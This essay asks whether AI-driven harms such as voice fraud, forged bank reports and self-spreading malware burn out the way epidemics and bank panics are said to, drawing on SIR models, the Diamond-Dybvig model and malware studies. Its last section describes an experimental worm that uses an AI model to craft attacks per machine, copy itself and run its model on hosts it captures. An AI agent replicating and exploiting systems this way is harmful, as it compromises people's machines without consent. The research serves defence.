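# Why AI-driven harms may not burn out on their own, as epidemics and panics are said to

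## How epidemics end

An epidemic is a rise in the cases of a disease above the level normal for a society. In the textbook account, it ends without action by doctors or governments. Each case causes further cases until too few people are left to infect, and then cases fall. A financial panic is similarly said to end once cash is available again. Both accounts describe burnout, the decline of a harm through its own dynamics without anyone stopping it.

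Artificial intelligence has made several older harms easier to repeat. Software can now write and run frauds, imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, produce malware that copies itself, and generate abusive images with tools that reappear after a host removes them. The right policy depends on whether such harms burn out. A harm that fades by itself calls for patience and some help for its victims, but otherwise someone has to stop it or contain it indefinitely. The comparison with disease is easy to get wrong, because an epidemic can peak while most of the population is still at risk, and many epidemics never ended.

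### The SIR model

The mathematics goes back to 1927, when the epidemiologists William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the first models that sort a population into compartments. Ashby and Best (2021), in *Herd immunity*, give a short modern account. The simplest version has three groups: the susceptible, whom the infection can still affect; the infected, who can pass it on; and the recovered, who are immune for good. Their initials give the model its name, SIR. If S and I stand for the susceptible and infected shares of the population, two equations describe the whole course of an epidemic:

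dS/dt = −b·S·I

dI/dt = b·S·I − g·I

The recovered share is the remainder, 1 − S − I. The rate b is how quickly one infected person would pass on the disease if everyone around them were susceptible. The rate g is how quickly infected people recover, so an illness lasting ten days has g = 1/10 per day. The product S·I appears because infection requires contact between an infected person and a susceptible one.

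An infected person causes b·S new cases a day for 1/g days, or (b/g)·S in all. At the start of an epidemic everyone is susceptible, so S is 1 and the total is b/g, which is called the basic reproduction number, R0. As S falls, so does the total, which epidemiologists write as R = R0·S. Cases grow while R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

If a disease has an R0 of 2.5, 100 early cases lead to 250 more, and those to about 625. As the epidemic goes on, more and more of each infected person's contacts are with people who have already had the disease and don't catch it again. When only 40% of the population is still susceptible, R has fallen to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. The epidemic peaks at this point, although that 40% has never had the disease and could still catch it. After that, each case leads to slightly less than one new case on average, and the number of cases begins to fall.

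The share of immune people at which this happens is the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. For an R0 of 2.5, it is 60%. Ashby and Best put the threshold at 50 to 75% for COVID-19, with an R0 of about 2 to 4, and at 92 to 94% for measles, with an R0 of 12 to 18. They stress that the same pathogen can have a different R0 in different places, because R0 is the product of how many susceptible people an infected person meets, how likely each meeting is to transmit the disease, and how long the person stays infectious. Anything that increases contacts therefore raises the threshold.

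### Overshoot

An epidemic continues after it reaches the threshold. In the example with an R0 of 2.5, about 23% of the population is ill at the peak. These people each infect slightly less than one other person on average, and the people they infect pass it to fewer still, but because so many are ill at the peak, the epidemic takes a long time to end. By then, about 89% of the population has had the disease. The 29% who caught it after the peak are the overshoot.

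Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, derive the final figure from the equations above. If S∞ is the share that never catches the disease, then

S∞ = e^(R0·(S∞ − 1))

For an R0 of 2.5, the solution is about 0.107, so roughly 11% of the population is never infected. The overshoot is largest at an R0 of about 2.15, where it reaches just under 30% of the population. A disease with a lower R0 infects fewer people overall, and one with a much higher R0 has already infected most of the population before it peaks. The original form of COVID-19 was close to this maximum.

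Vaccination avoids the overshoot because it can bring a population to the same 60% immunity when hardly anyone is ill. R then starts at 1 or less, with few existing cases to cause further infections. A harm that declines only because it has used up its targets does overshoot, so it does more damage than the threshold suggests.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory against the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, a Brazilian city where the virus spread with few restrictions. They estimated R0 there at about 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot of 29%, close to the 30% implied by blood surveys. This match is only limited support for the model, because the same R0 implies a threshold of about 57%. Only about 36% of the city had been infected when R first reached 1, so something was slowing the epidemic much earlier than the simple model predicts.

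One possible explanation is that people do not mix evenly. Those with many contacts tend to catch a disease early, and once they are immune it spreads less easily among everyone else. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* (Crellen, Pi and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that, for an R0 of 2.5, this effect could lower the herd immunity threshold from 60% to about 40%. The other possible explanation is that people in Manaus became more careful.

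### What brings an epidemic back

In the SIR model the infection always dies out in the end, because nobody who recovers ever returns to the susceptible group. Change that one assumption and the ending disappears. Suppose that recovered people lose their immunity at a rate w, so that immunity lasts 1/w days on average. Epidemiologists call this version SIRS, since people travel from susceptible to infected to recovered and back to susceptible. Provided R0 is above 1, the disease now settles at an endemic level, a roughly steady share of the population that is infected at any time:

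(1 − 1/R0) · w/(g + w)

At a steady level, each case causes one new case on average, so R is 1 and the susceptible share must be 1/R0, or 40% in the running example. The other 60% are either ill or immune, in proportion to the time a person spends in each state. If illness lasts ten days and immunity lasts 200, then 10/210 of that 60% are ill, which gives an endemic level of about 2.9% of the population. If immunity lasts only 40 days, the fraction is 10/50 and the endemic level is 12%.

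These percentages describe a single day. At 2.9%, an average person catches the disease about once a year, indefinitely, and at 12%, more than four times a year. No one has stopped the disease, and it has not burned out. R is 1, as it was at the peak of the first wave, and the number of cases holds steady because people become susceptible again as fast as others are infected.

Immunity usually fades gradually, which sustains more infection than a sudden loss would. *Extending susceptible-infectious-recovered-susceptible epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* (El Khalifi and Britton, 2023) compares the two while holding the total amount of immunity equal. For an R0 of 5, a seven-day infection and an average of one year's immunity, the endemic level was 1.6% with sudden waning, 3% with linear waning and 4.9% with exponential waning. Controlling the disease by vaccination took 0.81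 doses per person per year with sudden waning and 2.14 with exponential waning. A half-protected person can already catch the disease and pass it on, so a population of half-protected people is worse off than one in which half are fully immune. El Khalifi and Britton acknowledge that it is uncertain whether real immunity wanes exponentially, but the direction of the effect is relevant to any defence that weakens gradually before it fails.

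Births renew the susceptible group more slowly. Measles generally leaves lifelong immunity, but every newborn is a new potential case. In the running example, if births were the only source of renewal and people lived 80 years, the endemic level would be around 0.02%, less than a hundredth of the level with 200-day immunity. Even this slow renewal is enough to bring a disease back wherever protection declines. Before vaccination, the United Kingdom recorded between 200,000 and 800,000 measles cases a year. According to Ashby and Best, vaccine uptake reached the 93% threshold in 1992, and cases then stayed under 500 a year for a decade. False claims of a link between the vaccine and autism drove uptake down to 80% by 2004, outbreaks followed, and in 2018 the country lost its official measles-free status.

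The pathogen can also change. Influenza viruses mutate continually, so last year's immunity works less well against this year's virus. Occasionally two strains exchange genetic material and produce a virus to which hardly anyone is immune, as happened with swine flu in 2009. People become susceptible again, just as they do when immunity fades, except that it can happen to everyone at once. Rubin, Bushman and colleagues (2026) make this point about COVID-19 in *Seasonal forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity*, and consider fading immunity and changes in the virus hard to separate in practice.

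This kind of renewal produces waves as well as a steady level of infection. After a large outbreak, few susceptible people remain and cases drop so low that the epidemic seems to be over. Immunity then fades, R climbs back above 1, and the disease returns. In *Oscillation in the SIRS model*, Marenduzzo, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that the basic equations produce waves that shrink toward the endemic level, but that adding random variation keeps the waves going indefinitely. They point to the omicron variant in the UK, which caused eight waves about ten weeks apart, with peaks four to five times as high as the troughs and no lockdowns to explain them.

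Rubin and colleagues found a somewhat different explanation for the repeated American waves of 2020 to 2023. In 125,000 simulations, waves recurred several times a year only if immunity was short-lived, faded fairly abruptly and left little lasting protection. New variants changed the size of the real waves far more than their timing. The two studies differ on whether the classic equations plus noise are enough, but in both, the disease comes back because more people become susceptible.

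*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies these equations to AI, treating datasets and AI models as two populations that contaminate each other with machine-made data. In its simulations with waning protection, all 50 randomly chosen settings with an R0 above 1 went through shrinking waves and ended at an endemic level. This result follows mathematically once protection wears off. How fast protection wears off outside a simulation has to be measured, as it does for fraud or malware.

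### Behaviour that holds R near 1

People change their behaviour when a disease spreads around them, which the account so far has ignored. In a 2020 article for the economics site VoxEU, the economist Joshua Gans noted that R in the United States had started at about 3, quickly fell to about 1 and stayed near there through the summer. Recorded cases at that point amounted to 1.3% of the population, and even a generous allowance for unrecorded ones left the total far below a herd immunity threshold of 60% or more. Mobile phone data showed that activity at shops and other businesses had dropped by about 60%, that the drop began before the lockdown orders, and that the orders explained only a small part of it.

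Gans's explanation is a feedback loop. When many people are ill, others stay at home and take precautions, which lowers R. When few are ill, people relax and R rises again. R therefore tends towards 1, and the disease neither explodes nor disappears. This means a modest safety measure may achieve less than its designers expect, because people who feel safer take more risks.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, worked the idea out mathematically. In their model transmission falls as daily deaths rise: it is divided by 1 + (d/d₀)^k, where d is the current number of deaths per day, d₀ is the number at which people have halved their risk of transmission, and k measures how sharply they respond. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases stop growing once that divisor equals R0.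 Daily deaths then level off at about

d₀ · (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

For an R0 of 3, a k of 2, and a d₀ of 50 deaths a day in a population of ten million, the plateau is about 71 deaths a day. It can last far longer than the climb before it, because the number of susceptible people barely falls. The height of the plateau depends mostly on d₀, or how many deaths people will put up with before they change their habits.

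A delay between infection and death turns the plateau into waves, because people react to the epidemic as it was some weeks earlier. If they respond to the total number of deaths so far as well as the current rate, they stay cautious and cases fall quickly after the peak. Weitz and colleagues compared the model with data from 17 US states. The one clear mismatch was that people in most of the states had begun to move around more before deaths peaked. Growing fatigue with precautions would explain this.

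Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, in *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases*, simulated people who voluntarily take up protection when infections are common and later drop it. Several waves appeared, even without births or waning immunity. When the protection was strong and people kept it up long enough, the overshoot vanished and the epidemic stopped exactly at the herd immunity threshold. In the running example, that would mean 60% of the population infected instead of 89%. The caution doesn't lower the threshold, because people in the model eventually return to their old habits, so the population still has to become immune through infection unless a vaccine arrives first.

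A falling curve is weak evidence of burnout. After the first COVID-19 waves receded in 2020, some people suggested that many countries had reached herd immunity. But Ashby and Best report that blood tests showed only about 5 to 10% of people in most places had been infected, and cases surged again at the end of the year. The tests settled the question because they showed how many people were still susceptible, which the shape of the curve could not. Nobody has such a count for most AI-driven harms.

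### What historians count as an ending

Historians' findings about how epidemics ended in practice fit the model with renewal much better than the model without it. *How epidemics end* (Charters and Heitman, 2021) reviews research on plague, cholera, influenza, Ebola and other diseases. It concludes that few epidemic diseases have disappeared, and that smallpox is the only human disease anyone has eradicated. Far more often, an epidemic "ended" when cases fell to a level that people accepted as a normal part of life. Influenza and HIV have ended only in this sense, and cholera persists in much of the Global South.

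People have long described epidemics as over while the disease persisted or could return. John Graunt, who studied London's death records in the seventeenth century, held that a plague epidemic was over when plague deaths returned to their ordinary rate, which was above zero. Eleven Londoners died of cholera in the week of the national day of thanksgiving that Queen Victoria declared for its retreat. The World Health Organization declared the end of Ebola in Liberia three times in 2015 and early 2016, because cases reappeared after each of the first two declarations. Its last announcement warned that more flare-ups were likely.

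Plague may not have burned out on its own. It returned to Europe, Asia and Africa in perhaps 25 epidemics between about 1350 and 1830, and its last outbreak in Western Europe was at Marseille in 1720. Historians still disagree about why the epidemics ended. Some point to better nutrition, changes in rat populations, climate or sanitation. Many give much of the credit to quarantine and the surveillance of ports, which would mean that people stopped the disease. The plague bacterium survives in wild rodents, which epidemiologists call a reservoir, and still causes scattered human cases.

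The influenza of 1918 came closer to fading by itself. Deaths had returned to their earlier level by 1921, after the virus had become milder and most survivors had acquired some immunity. Its descendants kept circulating as seasonal flu. John M. Barry, a historian of that pandemic, said in Scientific American's *People, Not Science, Decide When a Pandemic Is Over* that a pandemic ends "when people stop paying attention to it". He also described the harm of stopping too early. In 1920, a new variant caused a fourth wave that killed more people in some cities than the second wave had, yet almost no city imposed restrictions against it.

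Charters and Heitman write about when societies treat an epidemic as over, rather than how much harm remains. A society can come to accept a disease as part of life at a very low level, or at a high one if people are tired or the victims have little say. The historical record therefore gives some support to the expectation that a first, explosive wave will subside, but very little to the expectation that the disease will then go away.

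### The possible brakes on AI-driven harms

The most direct parallel with the SIR model is that a harm might run out of targets. This requires that an attack leave its victims immune or otherwise out of reach, and that new targets arrive slowly. A security hole that one software update closes for good resembles measles in this respect. But some frauds can work on the same person twice, and a steady supply of new users or devices adds targets just as births add people who can catch a disease.

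A fraudster who loses money on every attempt has a reason to stop, and may do so while plenty of people are still vulnerable. A virus spreads whether or not anyone profits, so a crime could be easier to end than a disease. But AI lowers the cost of each attempt, which weakens the fraudster's reason to stop.

A harm may also end because its source disappears. The SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 was over when human cases stopped, but plague survived in rodents, which could infect people again. Stored copies of AI models are a similar reservoir, especially copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Removing such a model from a website does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

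People may learn to recognise a deception, as a body learns to recognise a virus. How well this protects them depends on the waning rate w. If people forget a warning within weeks, or if the deception changes form, the endemic level can stay high no matter how many people once learned to recognise it. Caution can also rise and fall with the amount of harm in the news, which makes the harm plateau.

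Technical filters reduce contacts. A spam filter or a blocked payment lowers exposure, the part of the harm that reaches people, without necessarily reducing attempts, the number of attacks sent. Like a lockdown, a filter lowers R for as long as it works and leaves the people behind it as susceptible as before. Somebody has to build the filter and keep it current, so a harm that declines for this reason has not strictly burned out.

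## How financial panics end

A bank run begins when many depositors try to withdraw their money at once because they expect the bank to fail. A panic is a run that spreads across many banks or markets. Panics supposedly end when liquidity returns, meaning people can again turn what they own into cash quickly and without a large loss.

Unlike an epidemic, which slows as it runs out of susceptible people, a bank run tends to speed up. Each withdrawal leaves less money for the depositors who wait, which gives them more reason to withdraw too.

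### The Diamond-Dybvig model

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed how a sound bank can fail just because its depositors expect it to. Banks make loans that take years to pay off, while promising depositors their money on demand. This is useful because people don't know in advance when they will need cash, but it also means a bank cannot pay everyone on the same day.

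*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the $100 in projects that return $2 per dollar after two years. If the bank ends a project after one year, it gets back only the original dollar. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows beforehand which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and expects to pay about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two.

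If only those 25 people withdraw, the bank ends $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives the remaining 75 depositors $1.81 each. Waiting pays better than withdrawing, so nobody else has a reason to withdraw early.

Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can raise $100 by ending all its projects, which is enough to pay 78 people in full. Those at the back of the queue get nothing, so every depositor has reason to rush. The bank fails and pays out $100 in total instead of $168, although its investments were just as good as before.

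Both outcomes are equilibria, which means that each person is making the best choice given what the others do. If a share f of the depositors withdraws early, each person who waits receives

2 · (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

If 50 depositors withdraw early, each one who waits gets $1.44, so waiting is still the better choice. If 60 do, waiting pays $1.16, less than the $1.28 available at once. The tipping point is 56.25% of depositors withdrawing early. A minor scare that leads people to expect 27 early withdrawals instead of 25 therefore fades by itself. Once people expect more than 56, nothing in the model stops the run before the money is gone.

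A bank can prevent this by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals, which is known as suspension. Depositors who can wait then know that $68 will stay invested and that they will get their $1.81 however long the queue is. They have no reason to join it, so the bank never has to turn anyone away. But real banks can't be sure how many customers need cash, and if 30 do, suspension leaves five without it.

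Deposit insurance avoids this problem. If the government guarantees the promised $1.28, the most it could owe in the example is $28, the gap between $128 of promises and $100 of assets. Depositors who believe the guarantee leave their money in the bank, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig argue that governments have an advantage over private insurers because they can raise taxes after a run begins, while a private insurer has to hold enough money in advance to make its promise believable.

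### Bagehot's rule and the panic of 1866

A central bank can also act as a lender of last resort, which lends during a panic when others will not. The journalist Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule in *Lombard Street* (1873). He wanted the Bank of England to lend as much as the public asked for, at a very high rate of interest, against any security that lenders accept in ordinary times. The high rate would discourage people from borrowing as a precaution. He warned that if the Bank turned away someone with good security, the news would spread through the money market in half an hour and deepen the alarm.

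Bagehot also explained that cash does not come back on its own in a panic because "everybody who has it clings to it". The Bank of England did the same in 1825, restricting its lending to protect a small reserve. The politician William Huskisson said that the country came within a day of barter. The Bank then lent in every way it could, and the panic subsided after a day or two.

The panic of 1866 began with the collapse of Overend, Gurney and Company, one of the most trusted credit firms in London. *Fighting the Last War* (Grossman and Rockoff, 2015) reports that the Bank of England refused to rescue the firm because it lacked adequate security, but increased its lending to others. Bagehot reports that the Bank had £5.8 million in reserve just before the collapse and lent £13 million of new money in the next few days. The reserve ran out. An 1844 law limited the Bank's issue of notes, so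 the government promised legislation to protect it from legal consequences if it exceeded the limit. Parliament never had to pass that legislation. Liquidity returned because the Bank supplied it with the government's backing.

In 1890 the Bank acted before a panic could start. Baring Brothers, a leading lender to Latin America, could not sell its Argentine and Uruguayan debt. The Bank first checked that Barings' assets would eventually cover what it owed. It then put £1 million into a guarantee fund and pressed other institutions to contribute. By the time the public learned of the trouble, the fund was fully subscribed, and no panic followed.

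### Illiquid and insolvent banks

The check on Barings is at the centre of a long dispute. An illiquid bank owns enough to repay everyone eventually but cannot raise the cash today, while an insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth. Bagehot's rule is meant to save illiquid banks and let insolvent ones fail, but the two are hard to tell apart in a panic because nobody knows what their assets would fetch in a calmer market.

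Carlson, Duygan-Bump and Nelson (2015), in *Why do we need both liquidity regulations and a lender of last resort?*, describe a range of views on central bank lending. Some economists would have the central bank supply cash to the market as a whole and let private lenders decide which banks deserve it. Others would sometimes help insolvent banks too. The main objection to generous lending is moral hazard, because banks take more risks if they expect a rescue. Carlson and colleagues favour lending freely when a shortage affects the whole market, and closing a bank in an orderly way when creditors flee it because of its losses. They would also require banks to hold enough liquid assets to give officials time to work out which problem they face.

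The distinction matters a lot if most runs hit banks that are already in trouble. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) studied American banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that ordinary published accounts could predict failures well. Failures that involved runs were also strongly linked to weak finances. Their review of the evidence, *Bank Failures* (2026), notes that creditors recovered little from failed banks, which suggests that most of the failed banks that suffered runs were insolvent anyway. Strong banks also face runs, but in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), Correia and colleagues found that these banks usually survive by demonstrating their strength, cooperating with other banks, or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

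Sound banks therefore seem rarely to fail purely because of their depositors' fears, but such fears can still do harm. Jamilov, König and colleagues (2024), in *Two Centuries of Systemic Bank Runs*, collected 308 episodes of bank runs between 1800 and 2023. They call a run systemic if total deposits in the country's banks also fall. Five years after a systemic run, economic output was on average 9.5% below its earlier trend, and the losses were about as large when the run had no basis in the banks' finances. Correia and colleagues, however, using local American data, found much greater damage after runs on weak banks. The two teams agree that many runs do limited harm, and Jamilov and colleagues found only minor losses when total deposits did not fall.

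### Cash without capital in 2008

The crisis of 2007 to 2009 shows what liquidity can and cannot do. *Ten Years after Bear* (Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, 2018) tracks the gap between the interest rate on three-month loans between banks and the overnight rate that markets expected over the same period. This gap widens when banks worry about running short of cash or about a borrower failing. It jumped on 9 August 2007, after the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage debt.

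The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began lending in new ways. It supplied dollars to foreign central banks, and after the run on the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 it lent to securities dealers as well as ordinary banks. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think these measures largely dealt with the shortage of cash, yet the gap stayed wide and peaked in October, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. It narrowed only after Congress provided money to rebuild the banks' capital, which absorbs losses, and after investors, reassured by official stress tests in May 2009, put in more. Until then, lenders could not tell which banks had the worst losses, so they treated all of them as risky.

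Carlson and colleagues emphasize liquidity more. The Federal Reserve's support for the financial system peaked at over $1.5 trillion in December 2008, and borrowers repaid all of the Fed's crisis loans on time. But many of those borrowers also received new capital from the government, so the repayments do not show that the loans alone would have been enough.

Secured lending can even make a run worse. Calomiris (2016), in *History as an antidote to misunderstandings about the lender of last resort*, describes how this happened in the Depression. A weak bank that borrowed from the government pledged its best assets as security, which left less for depositors if it failed. From March 1933 the government instead bought preferred stock, whose owners get paid only after depositors do. This helped many banks stem withdrawals, although officials still had to close the deeply insolvent ones.

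### The runs of March 2023

The lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures* point out that the banks that failed in March 2023 had lost heavily on long-term securities. The largest was Silicon Valley Bank in California. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money early. They took out $42 billion on 9 March. Regulators closed the bank the next day and closed Signature Bank in New York on 12 March.

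That evening the government announced that it would protect every deposit at both banks, including those above the limit. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against government bonds, valuing them at face value instead of their lower market price. This went further than Bagehot's rule, since a bank could borrow more than its bonds would have sold for. The wider run slowed, but First Republic, another Californian bank with many uninsured deposits, failed on 1 May.

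### What each kind of ending costs

Some panics have continued until enough banks failed. In the early 1930s the Federal Reserve chose not to act as lender of last resort, and waves of bank failures followed. In Calomiris's account, banks that lose deposits cut their lending, which lowers the price of risky assets and causes more borrowers to default, and the new losses frighten more depositors. The cycle can stop once the weak banks have failed and prices have fallen far enough, but by then many sound businesses have lost access to credit.

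Suspension, in which banks stop paying out cash, is quicker. American banks regularly suspended payments during panics before the country had deposit insurance. Doing so halted the runs but hurt customers who needed their money for wages or supplies. Diamond and Dybvig cite the view that the Federal Reserve made the runs of the 1930s worse by discouraging banks from suspending early. The week-long bank closure in 1933 was more severe than any earlier suspension.

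A rescue shifts the cost to taxpayers and encourages banks to take risks later. Calomiris notes that bailouts have also generally failed to prevent long contractions in lending and severe falls in output. Jamilov and colleagues found that the loss of output after a systemic run was 3.8 percentage points smaller where the government guaranteed the banks' debts. Runs were less likely to become systemic in countries with a central bank, but once they did, a lender of last resort reduced the damage only a little. These are correlations, and governments that can afford a guarantee may differ from others in ways that also help their economies recover.

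Some panics end once liquidity returns, but in 1825 and 1866 it returned because a central bank provided it. In 2008 cash alone was not enough, because the banks had real losses that someone had to cover.

### When a backstop can work

A backstop is an institution that ends a panic by guaranteeing the assets people are fleeing or lending against them. It can stop a run cheaply because depositors withdraw when they expect others to. If they believe their money is safe, most no longer have a reason to withdraw.

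For this to happen, the institution needs enough money to make its promise believable. Grossman and Rockoff point out that a central bank that issues its own currency can print whatever a run demands, while one tied to gold can run short, and a rumour that it is doing so may worsen the crisis. People also need to know that help will come. Diamond and Dybvig warn that if a lender of last resort can choose whether to act, doubts about its willingness can set off a run. Calomiris adds that a democracy will grant such large powers only if the public thinks the institution uses them fairly. In return for its privileges, the Bank of England had to give the state its windfall profits from crises.

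Among AI-driven harms, a bank run set off by a fabricated report comes closest to meeting these conditions. Diamond observes that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could cause a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect others to believe it. A forged audit or a fake video of a bank's chief executive could work the same way if enough depositors saw it. A denial might not stop the run, since it would have to convince each depositor that all the others believed it too. A guarantee makes this less of a problem, because insured depositors can ignore what others do. If the findings of Correia and colleagues apply here, such a forgery would be most dangerous to a bank that was already weak.

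The guarantee would not stop people from making forgeries, but it would remove most of their effect on depositors. A guarantee would not do the same for ordinary fraud, because a criminal who imitates a relative's voice needs only one person to believe the call, and profits regardless of what everyone else expects. A promise to reimburse the victim limits the victim's loss but leaves the criminal with the money. Malware depends even less on expectations, since it can enter a computer with an unpatched security hole whether or not the owner feels safe.

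## Computer worms and self-copying AI agents

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. Among AI-driven harms, it most closely resembles an infectious disease. An ordinary worm can infect only machines with the security holes its authors chose, so these machines are like the people susceptible to a disease. Installing a patch, the software update that closes a hole, makes a machine permanently immune.

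In 2017, the WannaCry worm locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that patching has been enough to interrupt worms of this kind because each one carries a fixed list of attacks.

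### Why most outbreaks collapse early

Most malware fades long before it reaches every machine it could infect. *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* (Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2020) followed 139,962 strains of malware between April 2017 and December 2018, using reports from Microsoft's built-in antivirus program, which runs on over half a billion computers. The data included about 30 million infections from the strains' first 72 hours. All of the strains reached more than 200 machines, but half never got beyond about 400.

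Most computers reported no infections in the 21 months, while the most frequently infected 0.6% reported 10% of all infections. Like people with many contacts in an epidemic, these machines tend to catch a new strain first, so it spreads quickly until few of them are left to infect.

An outbreak can end much sooner when a few machines are far easier to infect than the rest. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines, ten of which are 100 times as easy to infect as the others, and a worm starts with an R0 of 1.5. Those ten machines account for about half of the early infections. R falls to 1 after only about 17 infections, and the outbreak ends after about 35. If all 1,000 machines were equally easy to infect, the same R0 would lead to about 580 infections.

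A fast start is a poor guide to how far malware will spread. Muchnik and colleagues found that for most of the strains they studied, faster early growth went with a smaller final reach. From the beginning, the few strains that spread very widely infected a larger share of the computers that typical malware leaves alone, so the researchers could identify these strains early by looking at which machines they infected.

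Defenders probably caused some of the decline, since antivirus updates often remove a strain from many computers at once. Depletion also protects only against the strain that caused it. The most exposed machines appear so often in the data because catching one strain did not make them immune to the next. Thousands of separate outbreaks can therefore burn out while the total amount of malware stays high.

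The same thing happens with infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other private data from a computer. They usually spread by deception, such as by posing as a free copy of expensive software. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) identified 177 infostealer campaigns from the summer of 2025, of which 128 imitated ordinary software and 49 imitated tools for video games.

On average, the software campaigns had 48% of their infections in the first five days and 64% in the first ten. Longer campaigns also had fewer infections per day, with the average rate falling roughly as t^−0.6, where t is the campaign's length in days. A campaign four times as long would have about 44% of the daily rate, and so about 1.7 times as many infections in total.

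This formula compares different campaigns, so it does not describe how any single campaign declines. Part of the relationship also follows from the arithmetic, because dividing infections by fewer days gives a higher daily rate. Campaigns of up to a week averaged 3.5 recorded infections a day, and those of 15 to 28 days averaged 0.7. The average rose to about 1.2 for campaigns of 29 days or more, because a few of them remained very active.

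Ruellan suggests that software campaigns fade because each one imitates a particular version of a product, and that version soon goes out of date. The next version then gives criminals something new to imitate. But among campaigns aimed at gamers that lasted more than a week, the longer ones had more infections per day, perhaps because a tool can become popular in a gaming community at any time. The data cover only 47 days, so they cannot show how either kind of campaign develops over several months.

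### Infections that persist for years

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, spread much faster than it disappeared. *Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2014) reports 430,135 infected internet addresses on 21 November 2008, the day the worm broke out. Microsoft had already released a patch, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009. Security companies and internet registries then cut most of the infected machines off from the worm's creators, who eventually abandoned it.

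Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used six years of records to track infections in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, long after the patch came out. The peak came earlier in countries where the worm had grown faster, which suggests that it had run out of vulnerable machines. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At this rate, infections halve about every 18 months and take almost ten years to fall to 1% of their peak.

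Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Differences in wealth, technical development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari said that the people who still had the worm "might remain infected forever".

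An abandoned infection can still be dangerous. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious infection, and found that 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% in day-by-day comparisons, which is high for two infections that each affected a small share of internet users. Some owners evidently leave their machines open to repeated attacks.

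Conficker at least declined, but Mozi, which infects routers, video recorders and other connected devices, seems to have settled at an endemic level. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program meant to shut it down. In 2025, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still reported about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier researchers had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

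Nobody appears to be maintaining Mozi. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions, and the most recent security hole Mozi used dated from 2022. Half of the infections they tracked lasted less than about ten hours, so new infections must have been constantly replacing old ones, probably because many devices never receive a patch and people keep connecting old ones. In September 2025, infections at one internet provider in Pakistan jumped from 4 to about 1,000, which the researchers tentatively attribute to newly connected old equipment.

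### A worm that adapts to each machine

Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In each of 15 trials, they released the worm into an isolated test network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and smaller connected devices, and let it run for seven days without human help.

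On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and placed working copies of itself on 20.4. It needed about five days to reach half the network. In some runs the chain of copies was seven generations long. The worm successfully attacked 73.8% of the machines where it had correctly identified the security hole.

The worm can also run its model on machines it has captured, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for computing power or use a company's AI service. The main experiments did not test this, because the researchers had too few processors and used a shared pool instead. In a separate test, the worm set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real worm starting from one suitable machine might spread more slowly than theirs did.

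Patching one security flaw doesn't stop a worm like this, because it can infect any machine with a weakness the model can find and use, including a reused password or a badly chosen setting.

Suppose a worm can exploit ten kinds of weakness, each present on a random 10% of machines. About 65% of machines have at least one, and removing one kind lowers this only to 61%. If the worm's R would be 2 with every machine vulnerable, defenders would have to remove four of the ten kinds to bring R below 1. Real weaknesses tend to cluster on neglected machines, so the exact figures would differ, but a single patch would still leave most of the vulnerable machines open to infection.

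Each newly announced security hole also works like a mutation in a virus, making more machines susceptible until their owners install the patch. Three of the test machines had holes that became public only after the model's training had ended. When given the published information about these holes, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm can also reinfect a machine if its owner cleans it without fixing the weakness.

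The worm's growth was steady at first, then slowed as it ran out of machines that were easy to take over. This protection may not last, because it depended partly on the model's mistakes. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and in two-thirds of the failures it had chosen a suitable attack but made mistakes carrying it out. A better model would make fewer mistakes, so a later worm could take over machines that resisted this one, even if those machines hadn't changed.

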